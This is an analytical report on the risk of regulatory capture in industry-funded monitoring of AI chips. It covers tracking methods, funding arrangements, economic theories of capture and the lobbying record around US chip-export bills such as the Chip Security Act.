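# Regulatory capture risk in industry-funded monitoring of AI hardware

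## What AI hardware monitoring is, who pays for it and what counts as capture

AI hardware monitoring is the gathering of information about the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence: where the chips are, who holds them and how they are used. A monitoring regime is the set of rules, devices, inspections and institutions that a public authority uses to get this information. As of 2026, parts of such a regime exist, mainly in the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China and wants to know whether the chips arrive there anyway. Much of the knowledge a regime needs is held by companies that design and sell the chips, such as Nvidia and AMD, and by companies that make the equipment for manufacturing them, such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. These companies would also pay part of the cost of monitoring, and the rules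 affect their sales. Their position creates a risk of regulatory capture, which occurs when industry influence, through identifiable means, produces a policy outcome against the public interest.

### Why governments can monitor AI chips

The technical inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds, but computing power comes from physical hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to ship chips, and officials can count them and work out how many operations they can perform. The supply chain also depends on very few companies.

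The AI chip industry is concentrated in a few companies, which bears directly on the risk of capture. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* put TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90%. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced in 2023. A rule can therefore target them and leave almost all other chips alone.

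A regulator therefore has only a handful of companies to deal with, but they are also the only ones it can learn from. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, favours monitoring devices. It describes the leading US chip firms as "uniquely positioned" to research them because they have the technical knowledge, the staff and the core technology.

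In the United States the main authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. BIS sets the performance levels above which a chip needs an export licence, and it maintains the Entity List, a blacklist that exporters check their buyers against. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CNAS reported that in late 2024 neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to find out who held a chip once it had left the country. A smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list.

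US lawmakers want better monitoring of AI hardware mainly because of smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Later that year Bloomberg traced recent Nvidia hardware to a data centre in Shanghai, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that the hardware had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

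### What an authority could learn, and by what means

An authority may want to know where a chip is, who holds it, how much computing it performs and for what purpose, but no single method provides all of this information.

The simplest method is inspection, in which someone visits the data centre that received the chips and checks that they are still there. Nvidia stated on 30 November 2026 that it would continue to verify products at customer sites after shipment. An inspection is good evidence that the chips are there on the day of the visit, but the evidence weakens after that. CNAS describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then sent them to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly argues that inspectors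 should arrive at random or at very short notice.

Some monitoring relies on company statements, which cost less than technical checks but are weaker evidence. For example, a buyer declares where its chips are, or a developer reports how much computing went into a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the field, found that the European, US and British approaches had all relied on companies' own figures and that none had established an independent technical check.

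A timed signal, or ping, gives evidence of location that the owner of the chip cannot simply assert. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Congested networks and indirect cable routes add delay, so a chip can look farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as the reply really comes from that chip. With well-placed servers, an authority could confirm that a chip is outside China without learning its exact location.

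Timing a reply can locate a chip only if the reply comes from that chip, so timing needs to be combined with attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and configuration. Nvidia described its version in a technical post in May 2026. Software on the server measures the chip's state, and the chip signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The software sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's verification service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the chip's firmware and returns a pass or a fail. If a smuggler replaced the missing chip with a different device, that device would lack the right certificate. Attestation by itself proves which chip is present and whether anyone has tampered with its configuration, but not where the chip is.

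Attestation is in commercial use, but Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for the owners and operators of its chips, supports it only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Timing is in early use, since the service also records network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on The Register. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make some such mechanism compulsory for exported chips, lists pings alongside inspections and company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December 2026 the bill was close to passage but not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

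A chip's location does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent computing time in another country over the internet without importing any chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called cloud access the path of least resistance for buyers blocked by export controls, and described a shift from blocking shipments to managing how customers use computing power. A Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

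Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, hold the best evidence for this purpose. Their billing systems already record how many chips a customer used and for how long, and the companies can check a customer's identity much as banks do. They can also infer the type of work. Ansari cites classifiers, trained on records from a research computing centre, that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic. These classifiers are a promising prototype for customers who cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can show that a large cluster is running, but their readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

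On-chip metering, in which the chip would count its own operations, is still a proposal. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Together they would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100. Another would put a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case to watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. The cheapest would reuse the H100's existing performance counters, but engineers built those for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari found no working prototype of a meter fit for governance and quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips in use would have one. Offline licences, under which a chip slows down or stops once it has done the work its licence allows, are at a similar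 stage, as is an international registry of AI chips.

Experts disagree about whether hardware can be made good enough to verify an agreement between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. So when a company tells a legislator that a mechanism is infeasible, that may be a fair technical opinion, a self-interested one, or both.

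### Four ways to pay

The source of funding for inspectors, servers and software affects who controls the monitoring. Under a public budget, the legislature approves the funds and the authority does the monitoring or commissions it. In levy-funded monitoring, companies must pay a charge set by law and have no say in who monitors them. In client-pays monitoring, the monitored company chooses and pays its own auditor or test laboratory. In vendor-run monitoring, the company that makes the product also builds and operates its monitoring system.

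| Arrangement | Who chooses the monitor | Who holds the data | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | The authority | The authority | The legislature, by cutting the budget |
| Levy-funded | The authority | The authority | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Client-pays | The monitored company | The auditor and the company; the authority usually gets a report | The company, by hiring another auditor |
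| Vendor-run | The vendor, which appoints itself | The vendor | The vendor, and also the customer where participation is voluntary |

The table shows the typical form of each arrangement, but a law can change any of the features listed. For example, it could bar a company from dismissing its auditor or require a vendor to send raw data to the government.

People use "industry-funded" for levy-funded, client-pays and vendor-run monitoring, which hides large differences in risk. A company that pays a levy cannot withhold its money from an inspector it dislikes. It can still lobby over the rate, and an authority funded by the levy has some reason to want the industry to prosper. A client-paid auditor faces more personal pressure, because the company that receives an unwelcome report also decides whether to hire that auditor again. In a vendor-run system, the main issue is control of information.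 The vendor decides what its software measures, sees the results before any official does, and has a commercial interest in the customers whose chips it checks.

Fleet Intelligence shows how the terms of a monitoring service can change while the vendor keeps control of it. Nvidia offers the service for free, and the data go to Nvidia's own cloud. Use was optional when Nvidia first introduced the service, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign customers to use it.

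Public funding does not guarantee independence either. Companies can lobby to keep an agency's budget small, and an agency with few engineers will ask the industry to explain the technology, whoever pays the salaries. Some funding falls outside all four arrangements. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, with a fund that would draw on fines for export violations, Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported. Law-abiding companies would pay nothing, and the fund's income would depend on how many offenders were caught.

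Actual regimes will probably mix these forms. For example, when BIS officials use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence to audit a data centre, taxpayers fund the audit but Nvidia supplies the evidence.

### When influence becomes capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Critics often use the term more loosely, to mean only that a company liked a rule. Wei, Ezell and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, because companies know things that regulators need to know.

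Industry can capture a regulator through open advocacy, donations, and jobs that move people back and forth between agency and industry. Shared backgrounds can also lead officials to see matters as the industry does. The most relevant mechanism for technical monitoring is information capture, in which industry gains influence because the regulator depends on it for facts. Industry can also exert influence indirectly through academics, the press or private regulators, which would include an auditor paid by the company it audits.

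Three invented cases show how the test works.

Suppose BIS proposes to put a satellite positioning receiver on every exported AI chip. A chip designer objects and shows that the receivers get no signal inside a data centre. BIS drops the idea and adopts timed pings, which work. The company has influenced the rule and saved itself money, but this is not capture, because the public has lost nothing.

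Suppose that BIS wants to inspect 400 foreign data centres a year, but the legislature funds only 40 as part of general budget cuts. Smugglers soon learn that an inspection is unlikely. This is a policy failure that harms the public, but it is not capture, because no company influenced the decision. If chip designers had lobbied for the cut, it would count as capture, even though the inspections themselves would be the same.

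In the last case, BIS drafts a rule that requires independent location checks. Only the chip designers have test data. They give BIS the results of trials in which timing failed and withhold those in which it worked. BIS, which has no laboratory of its own, settles for a yearly written statement from each buyer. Chips then go missing, but the statements show no problem. This case meets both parts of the test, and the mechanism is information capture. An outsider who compared this rule with the underfunded one would see weak monitoring in both, so an accusation of capture needs evidence of how the rule came about as well as how it performs.

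Capture can also make rules too strict. In the classic account, which dates to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome regulation that keeps newcomers out. A monitoring rule might require a security module that only the largest chip designer makes and that a start-up cannot afford, without improving detection. Established firms also have commercial reasons to like some monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues observe that customers have bought Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk for AI training, in breach of its terms, and that a company could use monitoring to keep its cheaper products out of its more expensive market. Such a benefit is not capture as long as the rule also serves the public, but it does mean that industry support doesn't prove a monitoring rule is good. Industry opposition doesn't prove it either.

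The harder part of the test is deciding what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues do not settle which outcomes count as capture of AI policy, because people disagree about the goals of regulation. Chip monitoring has a narrower aim, to give the authority reliable knowledge about the chips, but even this aim conflicts with other public goods. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of governing AI through hardware. A company that argues for collecting less data may be protecting both its sales and its customers' legitimate privacy.

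### What the evidence can show about an unfinished regime

Nobody can count cases of capture in a monitoring regime that does not yet fully exist, and some of the available evidence is more direct than the rest. Economic theory identifies the conditions under which companies have reason to seek a favourable rule and officials have reason to grant it, but not how often capture occurs. Bills, lobbying disclosures and letters to legislators are more direct evidence because they record what chip companies asked for and how the text changed afterwards. However, a change that follows a request may have had another cause.

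Wei and colleagues relied on interviews because people can describe conversations that left no written record. They held 17 interviews in early 2024, approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and compared the answers with press reports and other public material. Such interviews help researchers learn which channels of influence insiders take seriously, but they are a poor way to estimate how often influence succeeds. Researchers who find some interviewees by referral may also hear from people who think alike.

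A tracking system in use shows who controls the data and on what terms, though its published figures are less informative. TecnoAndroid pointed out that the number of chips enrolled in Fleet Intelligence indicates how widely customers use the service but doesn't measure how well it works against diversion.

Other industries provide cases whose outcomes are known. The history of technical standards can show whether companies that wrote the specifications for a government mandate skewed them in their own favour. Official inquiries can compel witnesses and documents, so they can trace influence from a meeting to an accident in detail that journalists rarely match. But governments order inquiries after disasters, and regulators that did their job leave no such record, so someone who read only inquiry reports would overestimate how common capture is. Experiments and statistical studies address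 this problem by comparing monitors paid by different parties, and a well-designed experiment can isolate the effect of the payment itself. Their subjects will have audited something other than AI chips, so applying the results to chip auditors means inferring that similar incentives lead to similar behaviour. That inference is weakest for vendor-run monitoring, where there may be no separate auditor to study.

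## Economic theories of capture applied to chip monitoring

Economic theories of capture start from what companies, officials and voters each stand to gain or lose from a rule. Most do not require anyone to break the law. A regime can come to favour an industry because its companies care more about the rules than anyone else does, or because they know more. The classic theories were developed with railways, power companies, banks and polluting factories in mind, so applying them to AI chips is an inference from those industries.

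### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He and Claire Friedland had earlier studied electricity regulation and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), a University of Chicago publication.

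Stigler's argument begins with the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. With the state's help, an industry can obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that claim a share of it.

Such rules cost the public more than they bring the industry, so Stigler had to explain why a democracy accepts them. He argued that learning about a policy takes more effort than avoiding a small loss is worth. Suppose a lax monitoring rule earns a chip designer $100 million a year and costs each of 300 million people 50 cents. The public loses $150 million, but nobody will spend an evening reading export rules to save 50 cents, while the company would spend several million dollars to keep the rule. A legislator who opposes the rule therefore antagonizes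 the company and gains few votes. With chips, the public's loss is even harder to notice because it is a security risk instead of a higher price.

Stigler also thought it plausible that a concentrated industry can spend more on lobbying than one made up of many small firms. In an industry of a thousand small firms, each has reason to let the others pay. Nvidia dominates its market, so it would collect most of the benefit of a favourable rule and has reason to pay for the lobbying even if no other firm contributes. Stigler's claim was a conjecture, because economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups organise.

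Stigler's better statistical evidence came from the weight limits that every US state had for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits where trucks competed with them on short journeys, while farmers wanted to run heavy trucks. Stigler found that the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail journey and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road wear cannot explain that difference. A similar sign of capture in a chip rule would be a technical threshold that follows commercial rivalry more closely than it follows the risk of diversion.

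Stigler's other test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, was much weaker. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust.

The theory also has trouble with rules that hurt an industry. Stigler called them exceptional and said his theory could explain them too, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it. One reply in ProMarket argues instead that industry does not, as a rule, acquire regulation, and that regulators' beliefs and the information they find credible matter greatly. Another ProMarket essay objects that Stigler treats regulators as either subservient to business or untouched by it, and the state as a single actor. That objection has force for chips. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's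 effort to keep one chip bill out of the annual defence package, Eastland reported, but a year later leaders in both chambers of Congress approved adding three others.

Stigler's article is also easy to overinterpret. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it. Stigler explained why rules benefit industries, but benefiting an industry does not by itself make a rule captured.

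Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that laws written for a new technology encourage its largest companies to shape them, and may lock in early designs. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm, which courts adapt case by case. His warning about early designs applies to a statute that required one vendor's tracking method. His remedy suits chip monitoring less well, because awarding damages after a harm does not help export officials locate the chips.

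### Why officials stop short of giving industry everything

The economist Sam Peltzman changed Stigler's theory so that it could account for mixed results. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he imagined a regulator who sets a price and wants as much political support as possible. Consumers withdraw support as the price rises, and the industry gives more support as its profit rises. The regulator raises the price until

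support lost from consumers = support gained from the industry

for the last small increase.

A regulator who wants support will not give the industry everything it wants. The industry would like the monopoly price, which maximizes its profit. Profit changes little near its peak, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. The regulator will therefore settle below the monopoly price.

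The same reasoning applies if the regulator chooses how lax to make monitoring. Suppose officials can inspect up to 400 foreign data centres a year. Cutting inspections to 100 would spare chip designers a good deal of trouble, but eliminating the rest would spare them little more and leave officials with no defence if a journalist found smuggled chips. Peltzman's theory therefore predicts a weak regime more often than no regime at all. It also predicts that monitoring will become stricter after a smuggling scandal and laxer once the public loses interest.

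### An agency that can hide what it learns

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, journal article 1991) drops Peltzman's assumption that everyone knows what a policy does. Its model has three parties: a company, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the rules but depends on the agency for information.

The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not, so it may overpay a low-cost company. The agency investigates and either learns the truth or learns nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that the investigation was inconclusive. A low-cost company gains from that false report, so it has reason to reward the agency for making it.

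Laffont and Tirole observe that cash bribes are possible but uncommon, and they consider the hope of a later job in the industry more pervasive. Officials may also value friendly relations with the people they regulate and the absence of public criticism, and companies can donate to politicians who influence the agency. In each case, the company gives up more than a dollar for every dollar's worth of benefit that officials receive, because of the legal risk and because many officials care about public service.

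Congress can keep the agency honest if it makes reporting worth more than silence. In simple form, the condition is

reward for reporting ≥ k × company's gain from concealment,

where k is the share of the gain that can reach officials as favours or jobs. If the company must spend $100 to give officials something they value at $1, k is 1%.

For a sense of scale, take Nvidia's sales of less-advanced chips to China, which came to $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. If concealment protected a gain of that size and k were 1%, the reward would have to be at least

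0.01 × $2.4 billion = $24 million.

This calculation illustrates scale and is not an estimate. It uses sales where the model requires the gain from concealment, Nvidia reported those sales openly, and nobody has measured k. Still, it shows that a small share of a very large stake can exceed any bonus a government would pay an official. However, the government's reward need not be a personal payment. Congress can raise or cut an agency's budget, change its powers or hold embarrassing investigations.

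The model resembles chip monitoring in the evidence available to the inspector. An inspector who finds chips missing has hard evidence, but a report of "inconclusive" is nearly always believable because a timed signal can fail for innocent reasons. The model fits less well in other respects, since it concerns the costs of a monopoly whose prices the government controls. It also assumes a Congress that wants only the public good, an assumption Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification.

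Rewards cost taxpayers money, so in the model Congress also reduces the amount at stake by giving the company a weaker incentive to cut costs, which shrinks the profit that concealment would protect. For chips, Congress could reduce the stakes by leaving officials fewer licensing decisions for companies to influence. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas officials have approved sales of the older H200 case by case. But a ban probably also raises the price of a smuggled chip, and with it the gain from hiding a diversion.

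Laffont and Tirole's most useful result for monitoring is that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, because an agency's discretion lies in what it can keep from Congress. They also find that pressure from several groups can add up instead of cancelling out. In their example, a company and local environmentalists both want Congress uninformed, the company to protect its profit and the environmentalists to hold down production. In chip monitoring, a designer that wants to protect sales and a cloud customer that wants privacy could likewise both push to limit what the authority learns.

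When a vendor runs the monitoring, it can withhold data before any official sees it, and it does not need to share the gain with anyone. Rewarding officials for honesty does not help in that case.

### When the client chooses the auditor

A private auditor paid by the company it monitors faces a similar choice. Suppose an auditor expects to earn 500 in future fees, in any currency, from a chip designer, and finds that chips are missing. If it reports this, there is a 60% chance that the designer hires someone else. If it issues a clean report, it keeps the work but pays a penalty of 1,000 if anyone discovers that the report was false.

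An honest report costs the auditor 0.6 × 500 = 300 on average. A false report costs 1,000 multiplied by the chance of detection, so it is the less costly choice when that chance is below 30% (300 ÷ 1,000).

Other values change the threshold:

| Value of the client | Chance of losing it after an adverse report | Penalty for a false report | Detection needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 1,000 | Above 30% |
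| 1,000 | 60% | 1,000 | Above 60% |
| 500 | 90% | 1,000 | Above 45% |
| 500 | 60% | 3,000 | Above 10% |
| 500 | 0% | 1,000 | Any chance at all |

The last row describes an auditor whom the client cannot choose or dismiss. The auditor then gains nothing from a false report, so even a small risk of detection makes honesty the better choice. This change would not remove every temptation, since the auditor might still hope for consulting work or a job from the client. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested this change together with others.

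An auditor that specialises in AI chips has few other companies to turn to if it loses Nvidia, which makes Nvidia more valuable as a client and raises the threshold. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, but a small auditing firm may go bankrupt before it can pay.

The example is also relevant to proposals to let private bodies oversee AI. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and he recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom". His proposal covers software developers, not chips. Under a similar scheme for chips, competition might produce better and cheaper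 checks, but each certifier would know that a dissatisfied client could leave. The threat of losing authorisation would have to replace the penalty in the example, and it would deter certifiers only if the government could detect false certificates independently.

### What officials read and whom they trust

An authority can also be captured when it receives too much information rather than too little. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that US rulemaking gives companies an incentive to send regulators more material than they can absorb. Anyone may file comments of any length. The agency must consider them all and answer the significant ones, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Companies lose little by sending excess material, but reviewing it takes up scarce staff time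 at the agency. Public interest groups with small budgets drop out, leaving the agency to work through the technical detail with the industry.

If chip designers answered a proposed location rule with 20,000 pages of network measurements, five government engineers who each read 40 pages a day would need 100 working days to read them all. A university group with the resources to check only 500 pages could not respond to the rest. The companies would then control the discussion, even if every page were accurate.

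Wagner's argument needs some adjustment for export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most ordinary rulemaking procedures, including the duty to take public comments before issuing a rule, and from most court review. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but it can ignore a large volume of them more safely than an environmental regulator can. The exemption also gives outsiders fewer rights to see and answer what companies tell officials in private.

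An industry can influence officials without favours or paperwork. James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that officials are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status or people they know socially. He was writing about financial regulators, many of whom shared the banks' confidence in markets before the 2008 crisis. Higher rewards for honest reporting would not have changed those regulators' minds, because they were already reporting what they believed.

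A government chip engineer may have studied with Nvidia's engineers and admire their work. If Nvidia's engineers say that timed signals are unreliable, the government engineer may accept a short briefing as proof, yet ask a think tank for a full field trial. Identity can also reduce industry's influence, since officials who came from the military or the intelligence services may trust their former colleagues more than any company. Kwak's theory is hard to test, since officials may agree with industry engineers simply because the engineers are right. Better evidence would be a record of officials demanding less proof from industry than from others who made comparable claims.

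### Campaigners and companies that want the same rule

Companies sometimes profit from a rule that other people support on principle. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, so the bootleggers never had to defend the law themselves.

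In chip monitoring, the campaigners could be people who fear that smuggled chips will strengthen China's military. The commercial beneficiaries could be chip designers whose products already meet the proposed standard, or companies that sell tracking technology. Some of the tracking companies have made their case in a letter. The same pattern can appear among opponents of monitoring, when a company that wants to protect its sales relies on the arguments of people who object to surveillance.

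Such an alliance is not capture as long as the rule serves the public. The risk of capture is greater in the technical details, because suppliers follow the specification while campaigners tend to focus on whether a law passes.

### Which features of chip monitoring matter most

Under several of these theories, a dominant seller raises the risk of capture because it can lobby without waiting for partners and its auditors can hardly afford to lose it as a client. Secret designs add to the risk. If a chip designer says that a location check would slow its chips or create a security hole, an outside engineer may be unable to test the claim without access to the firmware. This secrecy is difficult to challenge because the company has a legitimate reason to protect that information from competitors.

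Classified evidence weakens outside checks on the agency. Intelligence about a smuggling route may reach only a few officials and a congressional committee in closed session. Journalists, academics and rival companies cannot see whether officials acted on it. An agency that ignored such a report would be less likely to be found out than one that ignored a published safety test.

Other features lower the risk. Stigler expected organised opponents to make favourable rules harder to obtain, and he found that states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Livestock farmers were the vets' customers and had reason to resist. American AI developers and cloud companies could resist in the same way when they want scarce chips to stay in the United States, but they may hesitate because they also depend on Nvidia for chips.

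National security agencies are a stronger counterweight. Their interest in where the chips go is as concentrated as a company's interest in selling them, and they can have their own sources of information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the supervising agency has power because Congress has no other source of information. An intelligence service that can contradict BIS reduces that power. But intelligence services also have their own aims, and a monitoring regime that served those aims at the public's expense would fail in a different way from one captured by industry.

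Public attention makes lax regulation politically riskier, as Peltzman's theory would suggest. In December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export compliance in a nationally televised hearing, Eastland reported. Television is unlikely to cover a dispute over who holds the signing keys for attestation or how many failed signals should trigger an inspection. Capture is therefore more likely in the technical rules that follow a statute than in the statute itself.

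### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that people allege capture far more often than they show it. Critics commonly see a rule that benefits an industry, or an official who later works for it, and infer capture. But the rule may have been sound, or officials may have made an honest mistake.

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of regulatory capture. The accuser must state what policy would have served the public interest, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser must then give evidence that the actual policy moved away from that standard and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this change and took action that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation,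 from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good but less than it should. Strong capture is an argument for abolishing or replacing a regime, while weak capture is an argument for repairing it.

The standard is demanding, and a real case of capture may never meet it if the evidence is classified or commercially confidential. But if the standard were lower, almost any compromise with industry would count as capture.

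A change to the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, shows how much the tests for capture require. An earlier text would have barred toolmakers such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China. The later text lets them do so with US permission, which Eastland called a small win for the equipment makers. The policy clearly moved in the industry's favour, but a critic would still need to show that toolmakers sought the change, that their efforts plausibly produced it, and that the public lost by it. There is a reasonable case that the public did not lose, because a company that must ask permission to service a machine has to tell officials where the machine is.

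## The record of lobbying on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment bills

Between May 2025 and December 2026, the US Congress worked on four bills about AI chips and the machines that make them. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require tracking of exported AI chips. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips that companies wanted to sell to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment there. Only the Chip Security Act would create a monitoring regime, but the other three bills help show how much influence the industry has in Congress.

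### Disclosed spending

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists rose from 4 to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, which drew on federal disclosures. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main US trade association of chip companies, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025.

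CBS News also put a total of nearly $10.5 million on the lobbying effort that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a member of SIA's board, helped to run. It did not itemise that total or state which years it covers. The two figures for 2025 come to

$5.0 million + $1.8 million = $6.8 million,

which leaves about $3.7 million unexplained. Spending in other years or by other companies may account for the gap. The $250,000 that SIA paid to outside lobbying firms does not, because the $1.8 million already includes it. Even $6.8 million may be slightly too high, since Nvidia pays dues to SIA and companies may count part of such dues in their own disclosures.

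Five million dollars is a small sum for Nvidia. The company's China sales, as Eastland reported them for the three months to October 2026, averaged about that much every five hours.

CBS News gave no figures for the toolmakers ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, but their financial stake is better documented. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had $19 billion of revenue from China in 2025, and that ASML earned around 30% of its revenue there.

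US lobbying disclosures report total spending, subjects and the offices lobbyists contacted, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Letters, public statements and successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of those requests.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification for every export-controlled AI chip before it went abroad. Licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. Commerce would also have had a year to study further mechanisms, such as ways to check what work a chip was doing, and two more years to require those it found appropriate.

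The text that went through the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 kept this outline but changed many of the terms. The table compares the original with the clauses Rehman quotes from the later text.

| Clause | May 2025 | March 2026 | Evidence that industry asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic tracking | 180 days | One year | Assumed only |
| Purpose of the mechanism | Verify location | Verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | Assumed only |
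| Permitted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | A list that includes inspections, company statements and pings; Commerce chooses | Answers an industry objection, but an earlier draft already had the list |
| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year | Assumed only |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time for checks and repairs | None; stricter for companies in one respect |
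| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Assumed only |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Commerce "shall", if it finds them appropriate | Commerce "may" | Assumed, though the timing fits |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Commerce "may" keep one | Commerce "may" keep one | No change |

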